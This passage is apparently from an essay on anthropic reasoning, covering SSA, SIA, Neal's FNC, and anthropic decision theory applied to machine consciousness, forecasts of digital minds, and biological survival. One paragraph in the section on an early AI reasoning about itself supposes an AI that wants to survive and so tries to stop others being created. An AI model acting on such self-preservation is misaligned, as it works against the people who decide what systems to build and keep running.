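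Other writers had come close to this idea. Bostrom suggested in a footnote that clearer or more intense moments might deserve more weight, and Ćirković, in *Forecast for the Next Eon*, had measured a civilisation's total experience by multiplying the number of its observers by the density of their observer-moments and summing over time. Pereira compares his rule to the fact that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. He also likes the rule because it avoids a sudden jump between an animal with no consciousness, which counts for nothing, and one with the faintest trace, which without weighting would count as much as a person.

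The machines in his argument are what Chalmers called AI++. They exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Pereira's premises are:

- If anyone creates one AI++, many will exist, because people or the machines themselves will make more.
- If many exist, most of the consciousness there will ever be will belong to them.
- Under size-weighted sampling, it probably doesn't belong to them, because we find ourselves with human minds.

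He concludes that we will probably not create AI++. This also makes human-level AI less likely, since progress might stop at any point before AI++. In the same way, learning that a road is less than 100 miles long makes it less likely to be at least 10 miles long.

Pereira considers whether human-like minds could stay common because future computers might spend most of their power simulating people instead of thinking for themselves. He replies that no computer can do more work when running a simulation than it could otherwise, so a simulated universe must be simpler or slower than the real one and should contain less consciousness. This doesn't quite meet the objection, which depends on how the machines divide their computing power between their own thoughts and simulated people. They could give half to each. Pereira grants that a simulation could save power by leaving out most of the world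 and keeping the minds, but he thinks such minds would have a much poorer world than ours.

Pereira also considers John Searle's Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written Chinese questions by following instructions. His answers are good, but he understands none of them, and Searle argues that a computer, which also just manipulates symbols, understands nothing either. Pereira replies that no single neuron understands anything, yet a brain does, so the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. He adds that engineers could build a conscious superintelligence on biological lines, since Searle accepted that the brain is a kind of machine. But if they mostly built ordinary digital computers and Searle was right about those, Pereira's second premise would be false.

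Pereira's conclusion covers the whole universe, not just the Earth. If one civilisation in a thousand built AI++, and these machines had a billion times as much consciousness as a civilisation like ours, they would still have about a million times as much as all the other civilisations combined. Whatever stops us from building AI++ must therefore stop nearly every other civilisation too. Pereira does not claim to know what the obstacle is, but he mentions that we might destroy ourselves or that AI++ might be very hard to build.

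### Why we are not ants

We can test the argument on ants, which certainly exist in enormous numbers. In *Ants are not Conscious* (2008), the mathematician Russell Standish concludes that ants have no experiences, on the grounds that he is not an ant.

He first raises an obvious difficulty, which is that China has about 50 times the population of Australia, where he was born, yet nobody would conclude from his being Australian that Chinese people are unconscious. He answers that only about a fifth of people are Chinese, so not being Chinese is no surprise. Coming from a medium-sized country is no surprise either, because there are many more small countries than large ones, which roughly makes up for their smaller populations.

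Animals are different, because small ones are so common that nearly all animals are tiny. Standish compares them by body mass, since "ant" covers thousands of species and "human" only one. From biological surveys he estimates that the number of animals of mass m is proportional to m^(−3/2). If all animals down to a mass of m₀ are conscious, the chance that a random one weighs more than 10 kilograms is

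(10 kg / m₀)^(−1/2)

If the smallest conscious animals have a mass m₀ of a millionth of a gram, about that of a tiny worm, the chance that a random conscious animal weighs more than 10 kilograms is one in 100,000. If only animals above 10 kilograms were conscious, the chance would be 100%, so under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) our size favours that hypothesis by 100,000 to one. Standish, using a method partly borrowed from Gott, calculates with 99% confidence that not all animals of ant size or larger are conscious. His confidence that not all mammals are conscious is only about 90%, which he considers too weak to rule anything out.

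It is hard to believe that a person could learn from their own weight whether ants are conscious. Standish says that we can also take his conclusion to be about which animals belong in the reference class, not which are conscious, and we can't tell from his argument which reading is right.

Size-weighted sampling offers to explain why we are not ants without denying that they have experiences. Whether it succeeds depends on how quickly consciousness grows with size, and nobody has measured that. With Standish's distribution, and 100 tonnes as the mass of the largest animal, we can work out what share of all animal consciousness belongs to animals over 10 kilograms:

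| If consciousness is proportional to | Share belonging to animals over 10 kg |
|---|---|
| the same for every animal | 0.001% |
| the fourth root of body mass | 0.3% |
| the square root of body mass | 29% |
| body mass | 99% |

We are typical if consciousness grows at least as fast as the square root of mass, and very untypical if it grows much more slowly. In the last row, half of all animal consciousness belongs to animals over 25 tonnes, so we should ask why we are not whales. Body mass is a poor measure of a mind, and Standish's distribution comes largely from insects, but with a better measure we would still be free to choose how heavily to weight large minds. If we choose a weighting because it makes humans typical, we can't then use our typicality as evidence about machines.

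Pereira admits that we don't know whether human consciousness outweighs that of other animals. He suggests that Φ (phi), the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory, might settle the question. Φ doesn't depend on the conclusion he wants, but using it could ruin his argument. Supporters of the theory generally hold that an ordinary digital computer has almost no Φ, whatever program it runs. If so, even a superintelligent computer would carry almost no weight.

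### Ways out of the puzzle

Perhaps nobody will build machine minds, or the machines won't be conscious, or there will be only a few of them with enormous minds. The table compares these three futures with one that has many conscious machines. Each of the four has a prior of 25% and is assumed to have 200 billion biological people. Each machine in the last row has as much consciousness as one human, and each enormous mind has a trillion times as much.

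| Future | Probability if we count minds | Probability if we weight them by size |
|---|---|---|
| No machines | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 10¹⁵ machines, none conscious | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 vast conscious minds | 33.3% | 0.01% |
| 10¹⁵ conscious machines | 0.007% | 0.01% |

If every mind counts equally, each of the first three futures has about 200 billion observers, nearly all of them human. Our being human is therefore equally probable in all three and can't help us choose between them. If you began by thinking unconscious machines three times as likely as no machines, you should still think so. Weighting minds by size makes our being human evidence against the future with a few vast minds, as Pereira intended, but it can't distinguish unconscious machines from no machines.

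The argument makes two futures more likely, one in which nobody builds superintelligent machines and one in which such machines are unconscious, but it doesn't show which to expect. The difference matters a great deal to biological people. If nobody builds the machines, people may stay in charge. Unconscious machines could run civilisation just as conscious ones could, and might kill everybody.

*The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, a forum post, makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. The argument applies only if people build AGI and fail to control it, and the post treats it as slight evidence that AGI would be unconscious. Its author is more inclined to think that this kind of anthropic reasoning is unreliable.

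In the discussion below the post, a commenter compares two universes. Each has 10¹¹ humans whose machines kill them, but the machines are unconscious in one universe, while the other has 10⁵⁰ conscious machines. Under SSA, a human should favour the universe with unconscious machines by 10³⁹ to one. Under SIA, the larger number of observers in the other universe cancels this, and the odds are even. The commenter considers the SSA answer wildly overconfident because half the humans are in each universe, so half would be wrong. But this assumes that both universes exist, in which case SSA also gives even odds. If only one exists, either all the humans are wrong or none are, so counting those who are wrong does not show which rule is better.

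Another possible answer is to exclude machines from our reference class. In a 1998 message, Bostrom proposed a test for who belongs in it. You imagine forgetting some fact about yourself and ask how confident you would be of each possibility. If you forgot your birthday, you could still give a sensible probability, about 1/12, of having been born in March. But if you forgot everything except that you were a material object, you could no longer think about probabilities at all, so Bostrom concludes that you can't treat yourself as a random object. He leaves open how far the test can be taken.

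The test seems to exclude ants, because nobody could forget enough to be unsure whether they were an ant and still reason about it. A digital copy of a human would pass easily, since it could have all your memories without knowing what it was running on. A superintelligence is harder to place, because even if you forgot every fact about yourself, you would probably still notice that you couldn't do its mathematics. If we exclude ants because they can't share our uncertainty, we may have to exclude superintelligent machines too, much as Hanson suggested.

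Olum rejects another argument for leaving out advanced beings, that they may have solved such puzzles long ago and no longer think about them. By the same reasoning, a physicist looking for a particle would have to leave out everyone who had already found it, and she could then learn nothing from her own failure to find it. He also points out that a civilisation could spread across its galaxy while its members stayed much as they were. Even if this is rare, the puzzle returns if it happens in more than about one in a billion civilisations.

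Pimbblet, in *Defining civilization utilizing anthropic reasoning*, replies to Olum that we should count only observers we have detected. Humans are then typical, because we know of no others. But a prisoner who counted only his own cell would always find his own colour typical and learn nothing about the other cells. The rule excludes future machines only because they haven't been built yet.

Finally, we may just be rare early exceptions. If there will be 10¹⁵ conscious machines, somebody has to live before them, and those people will all find their position strange. For supporters of SSA, this is the 0.007% in the table, which is possible but too unlikely to rely on, while those who reject SSA see no coincidence to explain.

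### Whether AI systems could be conscious

Someone who accepts the argument still has to estimate how likely conscious machines were before taking into account that we are biological. Researchers have begun to look for evidence, and *The state of AI consciousness research* notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ people to work on the question.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey, taken before the recent advances in AI, in which 82.42% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and 3.39% accepted or leaned towards it. Philosophers who rejected this view could still think that later systems might be conscious.

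The most systematic attempt to weigh the evidence is by Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. They used 13 "stances", which are theories or general views about what makes something conscious. Some stress intelligence, while others stress having a body or resembling living things. They asked experts how likely each system was to have each of 206 indicators, such as a model of itself. For every stance, they calculated how the answers should change the probability of consciousness, then averaged the results.

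| System | Probability, starting from 1/6 | How the evidence changes the odds of consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85% | multiplies them by about 28 |
| Chickens | 47% | multiplies them by 4.6 |
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | multiplies them by 0.43 |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.6% | multiplies them by 0.05 |

Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because the starting figure of 1/6 was only illustrative. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 30%. They put more trust in the last column, which shows that the evidence counted against the 2024 models, but far less strongly than against ELIZA. Sixteen experts assessed the language models, though ten completed only part of the assessment, and one expert assessed the humans. The newest models are much more capable than those of 2024.

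The stances disagreed sharply, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives an example of how much this matters. An optimist about language models assigns them a probability of 0.793, but changing only the weight given to different levels of description reduces it to 0.099.

Other researchers look for signs of consciousness inside the models. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) claims to find weak evidence in the language model Llama 2 and much stronger evidence in its successor, Llama 3.1, although it takes no position on whether machines can be conscious. Studies of human consciousness rely on what people can report, so Gurnee and colleagues searched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for representations that the model is ready to put into words. They were inspired by global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when a system makes it widely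 available to its parts. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on their work, adds that the system must also be able to report this information to itself, even if the system does nothing with it.

Under SSA, the fact that we are human would be much stronger evidence about machine consciousness than any of this. The indicators in Shiller and colleagues' model reduce the odds that the 2024 language models are conscious by a factor of about 2.3. If we learned that people would certainly build 10¹⁵ machines of some kind, SSA would reduce the odds that such machines are conscious by a factor of about 5,000. If the builders then cancelled their plans, the odds for the machines already running would go back up, although nothing about those machines had changed. A method needs very strong support if it makes the probability that a computer is conscious depend on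 a later decision about how many more to build.

### How many digital minds experts expect

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that somebody will eventually create one. The median probability of one existing was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Several participants lowered their later estimates because a catastrophe might happen first.

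Caviola and Saad then asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how many years later all digital minds together would match various numbers of humans.

| Number of humans matched | Median answer | Average answer, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
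| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. Those who expected fast growth noted that once a company can run one digital mind, it can copy that mind cheaply. According to one argument in the responses, the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a trillion such minds would need 10²⁷, and that much effective computing power may already exist when the first digital mind appears. Others thought that energy, money, regulation or lack of demand would slow growth.

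These figures measure "welfare capacity", or how much good or harm can be done to a mind, so they are closer to Pereira's weighted count than to a forecast of the number of minds. But most participants doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much in the first ten years, so they were not expecting a few vast minds. Caviola and Saad caution that people who think digital minds are likely or important were probably more willing to take part.

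If the median forecasts are right, digital minds would soon have had more experience than all the humans before them combined. If the 109 billion people born so far have lived for 30 years on average, their lives add up to about 3.3 trillion years. A trillion digital minds running at human speed would match that total in a little over three years.

Under SSA, anyone who counts machines as observers would also have to revise these forecasts drastically. The median forecast was a 73% probability that digital minds will exist. If there would then be 10¹⁵ of them, and 200 billion humans in either case, our being human lowers that probability to about 0.05%. Hardly any of the participants' reasons, whether about computing power, regulation or theories of consciousness, could change such a low figure much.

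### An early AI that reasons about itself

If digital minds become numerous, the first of them will be in an even stranger position than ours. An early AI could notice that it was among the first few million conscious machines and ask whether 10¹⁵ more could really follow.

An AI that knew it was conscious would have an advantage over us, because it would know that conscious machines are possible and that somebody had built one. It therefore could not explain its position by denying either. An unconscious AI might produce the same argument word for word, and we might be unable to tell the two apart, but the unconscious AI would not be an observer, so its position would not be evidence of anything.

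The AI would also have to choose a reference class. Suppose that ten million conscious AIs have existed so far, and that the final total will be either 100 million or 10¹⁵, with equal priors. If the AI counts only AIs, its early position favours the smaller total by ten million to one. If it also counts 200 billion humans, the odds fall to about 5,000 to one, and a human who counted both kinds would get the same odds. A human who counted only biological people would still have even odds.

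If the number of AIs were growing rapidly, the AI would expect that growth to end soon. Applying Gott's rule to births of AIs, it would estimate a 50% chance that the total ever created would never double again, and a 95% chance that it would never reach 20 times its present level. If the total doubled every year, it would reach that level in about 4.3 years, so the AI would expect growth to stop before then. People might switch the machines off, a catastrophe might destroy them, or a few larger minds might replace them.

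An AI that wanted to survive might try to prevent the creation of others, hoping to keep the total number of AIs low without dying itself. A total kept low this way would no longer be a sign that AIs were about to die out. But the AI would still face any other dangers that existed before, and people who noticed what it was doing would have a new reason to switch it off.

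## Do other rules for reasoning about one's own position give a different answer?

Under SSA, a future with N observers becomes less credible in proportion to N, because only one of those N observers has your birth rank. SSA assumes that you would exist however many observers there were. Supporters of SIA reply that you might never have existed, and that a future with more observers gave you more chances to exist. They therefore count your existence as evidence for large futures, and this exactly offsets the improbability of being so early.

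### How the two factors cancel

The philosopher Dennis Dieks raised this objection to the doomsday argument in 1992. Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact, Bartha and Hitchcock developed the objection in 1999, and Olum took it further in 2001. If H is a future with N observers, then

P(H | you exist and have your rank) ∝ P(H) × N × 1/N = P(H)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor N comes from existing at all, and 1/N comes from having one particular rank. Here is the calculation for the four futures, counting machines as observers:

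| Future | Prior | After you learn that you exist | After you also learn your birth rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 25% | 0.008% | 25% |
| Replacement | 25% | 41.7% | 25% |
| Coexistence | 25% | 50.0% | 25% |
| Biological future without machine minds | 25% | 8.3% | 25% |

Replacement has about 5,000 times as many observers as extinction, so its probability relative to extinction rises by that factor in the third column and falls by the same factor in the fourth. If only biological people count, the third column becomes 0.05% for each of the first two futures and 49.95% for each of the others, but the fourth column stays the same. If the priors are unequal, the fourth column still matches them.

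The third column describes somebody who knows that they exist but not what they are or when they live, and nobody has ever been in that position. John Leslie objected that it makes us sound like souls waiting for bodies, with better chances of getting one when there are more bodies. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, defends SIA but also dislikes reasoning from this position first, which he calls "inflate-and-claw-back". His version of the rule counts only observers with the same evidence as you. Each of the four futures contains one such person, so there is nothing to inflate or claw back. He admits he has no satisfying explanation for why a world with more people like you should be more likely to contain you. His best explanation is a God who pulls people out of a hat, and he finds the metaphysics of that suspicious.

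Neal gives a more down-to-earth case. A sailor regularly visits a woman in each of two ports, and both want a child by him. He tosses a fair coin and has one child if it lands heads, or one with each woman if it lands tails. On heads, he chooses the woman whose city comes first in a guide to ports that he has never read. You are his child, and you don't know whether he had another. Your mother was certain to have his child on tails but had only a one in two chance on heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Your mother would give the same answer, and because she existed however the coin landed, her reasoning doesn't require her to imagine herself as an unborn soul.

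If you then find the guide and see that your city comes first, you know you would have been born either way, so the probability of heads goes back to 1/2. Your city's place in the guide corresponds to your birth rank. The case doesn't refute the doomsday argument, though, because SSA with all humans in the reference class also gives about 1/3 before you see the guide, since one more child hardly changes the number of humans. The two rules give different answers only when the hypotheses differ greatly in the total number of observers.

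### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is about such a case. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. On T1 the universe contains a trillion observers, and on T2 it contains a trillion trillion. They are about to run a cheap experiment to settle which is true when a philosopher tells them not to bother. She argues that her existence makes T2 a trillion times as probable as T1, because T2 gives her a trillion times as many chances to exist.

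Suppose they run the experiment anyway, and the result favours T1 by a thousand to one. The philosopher still favours T2 by a billion to one. If a second result brings the total evidence for T1 to a million to one, she still favours T2 by a million to one. Many philosophers reject SIA because of this case, and it is hard to believe that anyone could learn the size of the universe by noticing that they exist.

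Carlsmith accepts that this is a very bad result, but he thinks we should consider living with it. He argues, in part, that the story is slightly unfair. Nobody should be certain of SIA, and someone who gave it 90% and SSA 10% might be only about 90% confident in T2. The story also has the philosopher losing her bets, which would almost never happen if SIA were right.

His better argument is that SSA can be just as presumptuous. Suppose that on both theories the Earth is at the centre of a finite universe, that everyone can tell whether they are at the centre, and that T2 adds a vast number of observers further out. Under SIA, the extra observers make no difference, because we know we aren't among them, so we should wait for the experiment. Under SSA, if they belong to our reference class, our position at the centre would be far more unusual on T2, so a supporter of SSA would bet heavily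 on T1 before the physicists ran the experiment. The doomsday argument has the same structure, with later observers in place of distant ones.

Carlsmith thinks SSA also has worse consequences, because it can make you confident how a fair coin will land before anyone tosses it. In a variant of his example, governments agree to toss a coin and to build 10¹⁵ conscious machines only if it lands heads. There will be 200 billion humans either way. If machines belong to the reference class, the fact that we are human favours tails by about 5,000 to one, so under SSA we should be 99.98% sure that the coin will land tails.

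In another of his cases, a boulder is rolling towards a puppy. You are the only person in the world, and you firmly resolve to create a trillion people, all unlike you, unless the boulder swerves. Under SSA, you should now expect it to swerve, because otherwise you would be very unlikely to find yourself as the first person rather than one of the trillion. SIA has a milder version of this problem. If a machine will make a trillion copies of you in sealed rooms when the boulder swerves, anyone who wakes in such a room should believe that it did. But before you enter the room, you should expect the boulder to roll on as it normally would, so you have no reason to build the machine to save the puppy.

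The comparison shows that people who reject SIA for being presumptuous can't comfortably switch to SSA. It doesn't show that SIA is true, and Carlsmith hopes somebody will find a better rule than either.

Neal argues that the objection conflates two cases. Theories may differ in how densely observers are spread through a universe of known size, or in the size itself. For the first case, he compares a theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow ring of the galaxy, say a tenth of it, with the view that they form everywhere. Suppose astronomers don't yet know whether the Sun is in the ring, and a few creatures made of hot gas live in every star, including ours. When the Sun's creatures discover us, they have ordinary evidence that inhabited planets are common, and they should favour the second view by ten to one. We have the same information, so it is hard to see why we should disagree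 with them. Yet if we apply SSA only to planet-dwellers, we get even odds.

The two groups would agree under SSA if both used a reference class that included everyone. But then the answer would depend on how many creatures live in stars, which seems irrelevant to planets. So SIA looks reasonable and not presumptuous on questions of density.

No such companion can help when the theories disagree about the size of the universe, since anyone we consulted would face the same puzzle. Neal concedes that a factor of a trillion seems unreasonable to most people. But he doubts that we have any sound basis for a prior about the universe's size, and without one we can't say the final answer is wrong. Olum suggested reducing each theory's prior in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. This would cancel the effect, but Neal finds it contrived.

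Infinite universes cause even more trouble for SIA. Tomasik points out in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that under SIA, if the universe could be infinite, it must be. Infinities also come in different sizes, with no largest one, so whatever size we settled on, SIA would favour a larger one.

The four futures differ in how many observers come after us but not in how many are in our position, and only the second number matters once we know our position. SIA therefore doesn't predict a large future for humanity, although people sometimes think it does. A person could find the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion absurd and still accept what SIA implies for biological survival. But the same factor N produces both results, and it would be arbitrary to use it only where we like the result.

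### Conditioning on everything you remember

Neal thinks we need neither SSA nor SIA. His rule, Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC), is to take everything you remember, however trivial, and ask how probable each theory makes it that *someone* has exactly those memories. "Non-indexical" means that you leave out the fact that this someone is you. The rule needs no reference class because it never treats you as a random member of a group.

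The trivial memories matter more than one might expect. Suppose you join an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, each number equally likely beforehand. Each subject sits alone and tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you considered only that somebody got this sequence, the probability of there being 20 subjects would rise from 5% to 6.9%. But you also know that somebody who went to your school and shares your opinion of rice pudding got it. The chance that any given subject fits that description is tiny, so the experiment is almost exactly 20 times as likely to include such a person with 20 subjects as with one. The probability of 20 subjects therefore rises to 9.5%, while the probability that you are the only one falls to 0.5%.

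SIA gives the same figures. In both cases, the weight of a hypothesis grows with the number of people you could have been.

The doomsday shift now disappears in one step. Your memories include roughly where you come in human history. Let ε be the tiny probability that the 60 billionth or so human has all your memories. The people born after you can't add to it, since none of them could remember living now. So ε is the same whether 200 billion people ever live or 200 trillion, and

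P(H | someone has your memories) = P(H) × ε / (sum of P(Hᵢ) × ε over all hypotheses) = P(H).

All four futures stay at 25%. Full indexical conditioning, the method of Brewer and colleagues, starts from the same memories but adds the chance that you are the one selected, and this addition brings the shift back.

FNC and SIA reach their answers differently, which Neal illustrates with the hypothesis that bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10²¹ times as many bacteria as humans. In Bostrom's form of SIA, our existence raises the odds of the hypothesis by a factor of 10²¹, and our not being bacteria lowers them by the same factor. Under SSA alone, only the reduction applies. Under FNC the odds don't change, because whether bacteria are intelligent has no bearing on whether a human with your memories exists.

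The same is true of machines. If people will build 10¹⁵ of them, whether those machines are conscious doesn't change how likely you are to exist with your memories of the years before. Under FNC, then, the fact that we are biological is no evidence that later machines will lack experiences. That question is left to the people who study minds and computers.

FNC's weak point is how it handles exact duplicates. Carlsmith describes a case in which God creates ten people whichever way a fair coin lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones, while on tails all ten get red. You see that yours is red. That was ten times as likely on tails, so both SSA and SIA give tails a probability of 10/11. But if the ten people are identical apart from their jackets, someone with your memories sees a red jacket on heads as well as on tails. FNC therefore leaves the probability of tails at 1/2,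 even though your red jacket is obviously evidence for tails.

Neal would answer that real people are never so alike. If the ten differ even in small ways, ten red jackets give ten chances for somebody to have exactly your experience, and FNC gives the right answer. He warns against drawing conclusions from fantastic assumptions, and he estimates how unlikely an exact duplicate is. Even if each neuron, together with its connections, stored only one bit, a brain could hold around 10^(30 billion) different sets of memories. By a generous count, the observable universe has had at most 10⁴² observers. A second person with your memories would be unlikely unless the whole universe is larger than the observable part by a factor of about 10^(30 billion).

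However, many cosmologists take seriously the possibility that the universe is infinite, and an infinite universe would be large enough for somebody to have your memories whichever theory is true. FNC could then never favour one theory over another, and experiments would teach us nothing. Tomasik adds that FNC favours universes this large, since they make it most likely that you exist somewhere. This is a serious defect in a general theory of evidence, but it doesn't rescue the doomsday argument, because FNC would then leave the priors of the four futures unchanged too.

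### Sampling the physical world

Tomasik also tries to keep what is useful in SSA without relying on the idea of an observer. He argues that physics has no sharp line around a mind, so it is odd for a basic rule of reasoning to depend on counting minds. His "physics sampling assumption" treats what you perceive as a random piece of the physical world.

He explains it with worlds made only of the digits 0 and 1. On one hypothesis the worlds are 01001, 10000 and 1010011101, and on another they are 11111, 10111 and 110100111. You see three neighbouring digits, 111. The first set has 14 places where you could read three neighbouring digits, and 111 appears at one of them. The second has 13, and 111 appears at five. Your observation therefore favours the second hypothesis by a little over five to one.

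Applied to human history, this rule gives a different answer from SSA and leaves the four futures at 25% each. Space and time contain the same number of places whether people, machines or nothing will fill the later ones, so the share of places that look like yours is the same in every future.

Physics sampling avoids drawing conclusions about our descendants from reasoning alone, but it leads to conclusions of that kind about empty space. Suppose two theories agree about every living thing, but one adds an enormous volume of lifeless space. Under physics sampling, we almost certainly don't live in the emptier universe, whatever astronomers find. The rule would similarly favour a universe that collapses over one that expands for ever and stays nearly empty.

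### Asking what to do instead of what to believe

In a February 2015 update, Tomasik called most of his earlier reasoning partly confused, after accepting ideas from Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai. Under Armstrong's proposal, anthropic decision theory, you keep the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, find every decision that must match yours because the same reasoning produces it, and choose as though you were making all those decisions together. The theory gives no rule for the probability that you are a particular observer.

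Tomasik considers a biased coin that lands heads with probability Q. If it lands heads, there is one of you, and if it lands tails, there are two exact copies of you. Everyone who guesses correctly gets one point, and you care about your copy's points as much as your own. The copies think alike, so they make the same guess. Guessing heads earns Q points in total on average, and guessing tails earns 2 × (1 − Q), so you should guess heads when Q is above 2/3.

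A supporter of SIA who cared only about her own points would also switch to guessing heads at 2/3. But if she also takes credit for her copy's point, she counts the copy twice and doesn't guess heads until Q is above 4/5. At Q = 3/4 she would guess tails and earn half a point on average, while guessing heads would earn three quarters of a point.

The answer also depends on what you value. If you cared about the average number of points per person rather than the total, tails would earn only 1 − Q, and you would switch at 1/2, as a supporter of SSA would. Armstrong concluded that much of the dispute between SSA and SIA is about what we value.

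The same thing happens with the future of humanity. Suppose the total number of people who ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion, and you can choose one of two tickets. One pays you a dollar if the total is small, and the other pays the same if it is large. If you care about your own money, or about the total welfare of everybody who ever lives, the tickets are equally good. But if you care about average welfare, a dollar raises the average a thousand times as much in the smaller population, so you would take the ticket on the small total unless the other paid more than a thousand dollars. You would bet like a believer in the doomsday argument while still thinking that the chance of doom was one half.

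Anthropic decision theory is an attractive way to settle bets, but it may disappoint someone who wants to know whether biological people will survive, because it adds nothing to the prior. Carlsmith likewise suggests changing one's decision theory to deal with conflicts between earlier plans and later choices, but he warns against confusing that with changing one's beliefs. Tomasik considers a case in which a hundred computers run one mind, two run another, and neither mind can tell which it is. He doesn't know what probability each should give to being the more common one.

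### Whether we have any reason to think ourselves typical

None of these alternatives to SSA assumes that we are probably typical observers. In *Are We Typical?* (2007), the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argue that this assumption has no support. It would follow if a physical process had picked us at random from a class of observers, but we have no evidence of such a process. They call reasoning as if there had been one a "selection fallacy". They argue that we should ask how likely our data would be to exist if a theory were true, and that a theory doesn't become less credible because it also predicts many other beings unlike us.

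They illustrate this with intelligent beings on Jupiter, whom Neal had also imagined. In his version, you believe there will be at most 10¹² humans, and that if there are any Jovians there will be 10¹⁶ of them. Under SSA, the fact that you are human makes Jovians 10,000 times less likely, and you can work this out without observing Jupiter. He also imagines a Himalayan village of 100 people. Visitors tell the villagers that theirs is the highest village in the world, but not whether the world has a few million people or a few billion. Under SSA, the villagers should favour the smaller figure by a thousand to one, because living in the highest village would be a bigger coincidence among billions. But some village has to be the highest however many people live below it, just as someone has to be the 60 billionth human however many come later.

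The usual reply is that science needs to assume typicality. Bostrom pointed out that a physicist in a very large universe can learn from a measurement only if she assumes she is probably not one of the few whose equipment failed, which sounds like an assumption of typicality.

In *Prediction and Explanation in the Multiverse* (2008), Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin defend typicality against Hartle and Srednicki, but they define the ideal reference class as all observers who have the same information. When those observers do an experiment, some get one result and some another, and each should expect to be in the larger group. This assumption is much weaker than the one the doomsday argument needs. It is enough to justify trusting a measurement, but it gives us no reason to expect to be typical of machines in the far future, because we and they never had the same information while waiting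 to learn which of us was which.

In a later paper, Srednicki and Hartle suggested treating any claim about whom we are typical of as another hypothesis, to be tested along with the physics. This weakens the doomsday argument considerably, because finding ourselves unusual can then count against the assumption that we are typical as well as against the future that would make us unusual. Suppose you give even odds to extinction and replacement, and also to our being typical of all minds or only of humans. We are certain to be biological in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, where machines replace us and we are typical of all minds, the probability is about 1 in 5,000. Given that we are biological, the fourth combination becomes very unlikely and the other three have a probability of about a third each. The probability of extinction rises from 50% to 67%, compared with 99.98% under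 SSA with machines in the reference class. The probability that we are typical of all minds falls from 50% to 33%.

### What follows for biological survival

In Bostrom's illustration of Leslie's argument, SSA raises the probability that only 200 billion humans will ever live from 5% to 98%. Under SIA, FNC and physics sampling, the probability stays at 5%, and anthropic decision theory gives no reason to change it.

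The agreement between several rules on this is weaker evidence than it looks. Neal had already decided that the doomsday argument was absurd when he presented a rule that avoids it, and Tomasik favours physics sampling partly because it avoids the argument. But the faults of these rules mostly lie elsewhere, in how they handle infinite universes, exact duplicates and the volume of empty space. If SSA is wrong, its error is in the step the doomsday argument relies on, which treats people who don't yet exist, and may never exist, as evidence about whether they will.

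SIA returns a person to her prior, which may be pessimistic. If she thinks on causal grounds that machines will almost certainly kill everybody, SIA gives her no reason to be more optimistic. She also can't use our early position to tell extinction from replacement or from a small population surviving under protection.

Under SIA, your probabilities also match the priors only if every future contains equally many people with your evidence. If the machines in the replacement future ran 999 exact and conscious copies of your present experience, SIA would multiply that future's probability relative to each of the others by a thousand. The probabilities can also differ from the priors when the question is how many civilisations like ours exist on other planets, because the number of people in our position varies with the answer.

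Under anthropic decision theory, the future that deserves most of your effort may not be the one you think most likely. Suppose the four futures are equally probable, and a cheap measure would slightly improve the life of every biological person born after us. The two futures in which 200 trillion such people live have half the total probability, but they account for more than 99.9% of the people the measure could be expected to help. Someone who cares about total welfare should therefore plan mainly for a long biological future, even if she thinks it has at most a 50% chance of happening.

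## Does having survived so far say anything about surviving this transition?

The arguments so far start from how early we live. We can also reason from the fact that nothing has wiped us out yet. Life on Earth has survived about four billion years of asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. This is less reason for confidence than it seems, because if one of those disasters had killed all our ancestors, nobody would be here to study the record.

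Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that we underestimate the deadliest natural hazards because some disasters could have happened but we could never find them in our own past. They call the range of such disasters the "anthropic shadow".

### Why survivors find few disasters in their past

Their example is an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. Suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in every million years, and that people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Now picture 1,000 planets with people on them. After a million years, 500 have had no eruption. The other 500 have had one, and people are still alive on 50 of those. So 550 planets still have people, and 50 of them have an eruption in their past. With P for the chance of an eruption and Q for the chance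 of surviving it,

P(eruption | people survived) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

The true risk is 5.5 times the risk estimated from survivors' records. If nobody could survive an eruption, every surviving population would have no eruptions in its record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give us no confidence about hazards that nobody could survive.

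A disaster can also be too small to appear in our past. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković points out that humans would not exist if the asteroid that struck 65 million years ago had been much smaller, presumably because the dinosaurs would have survived it.

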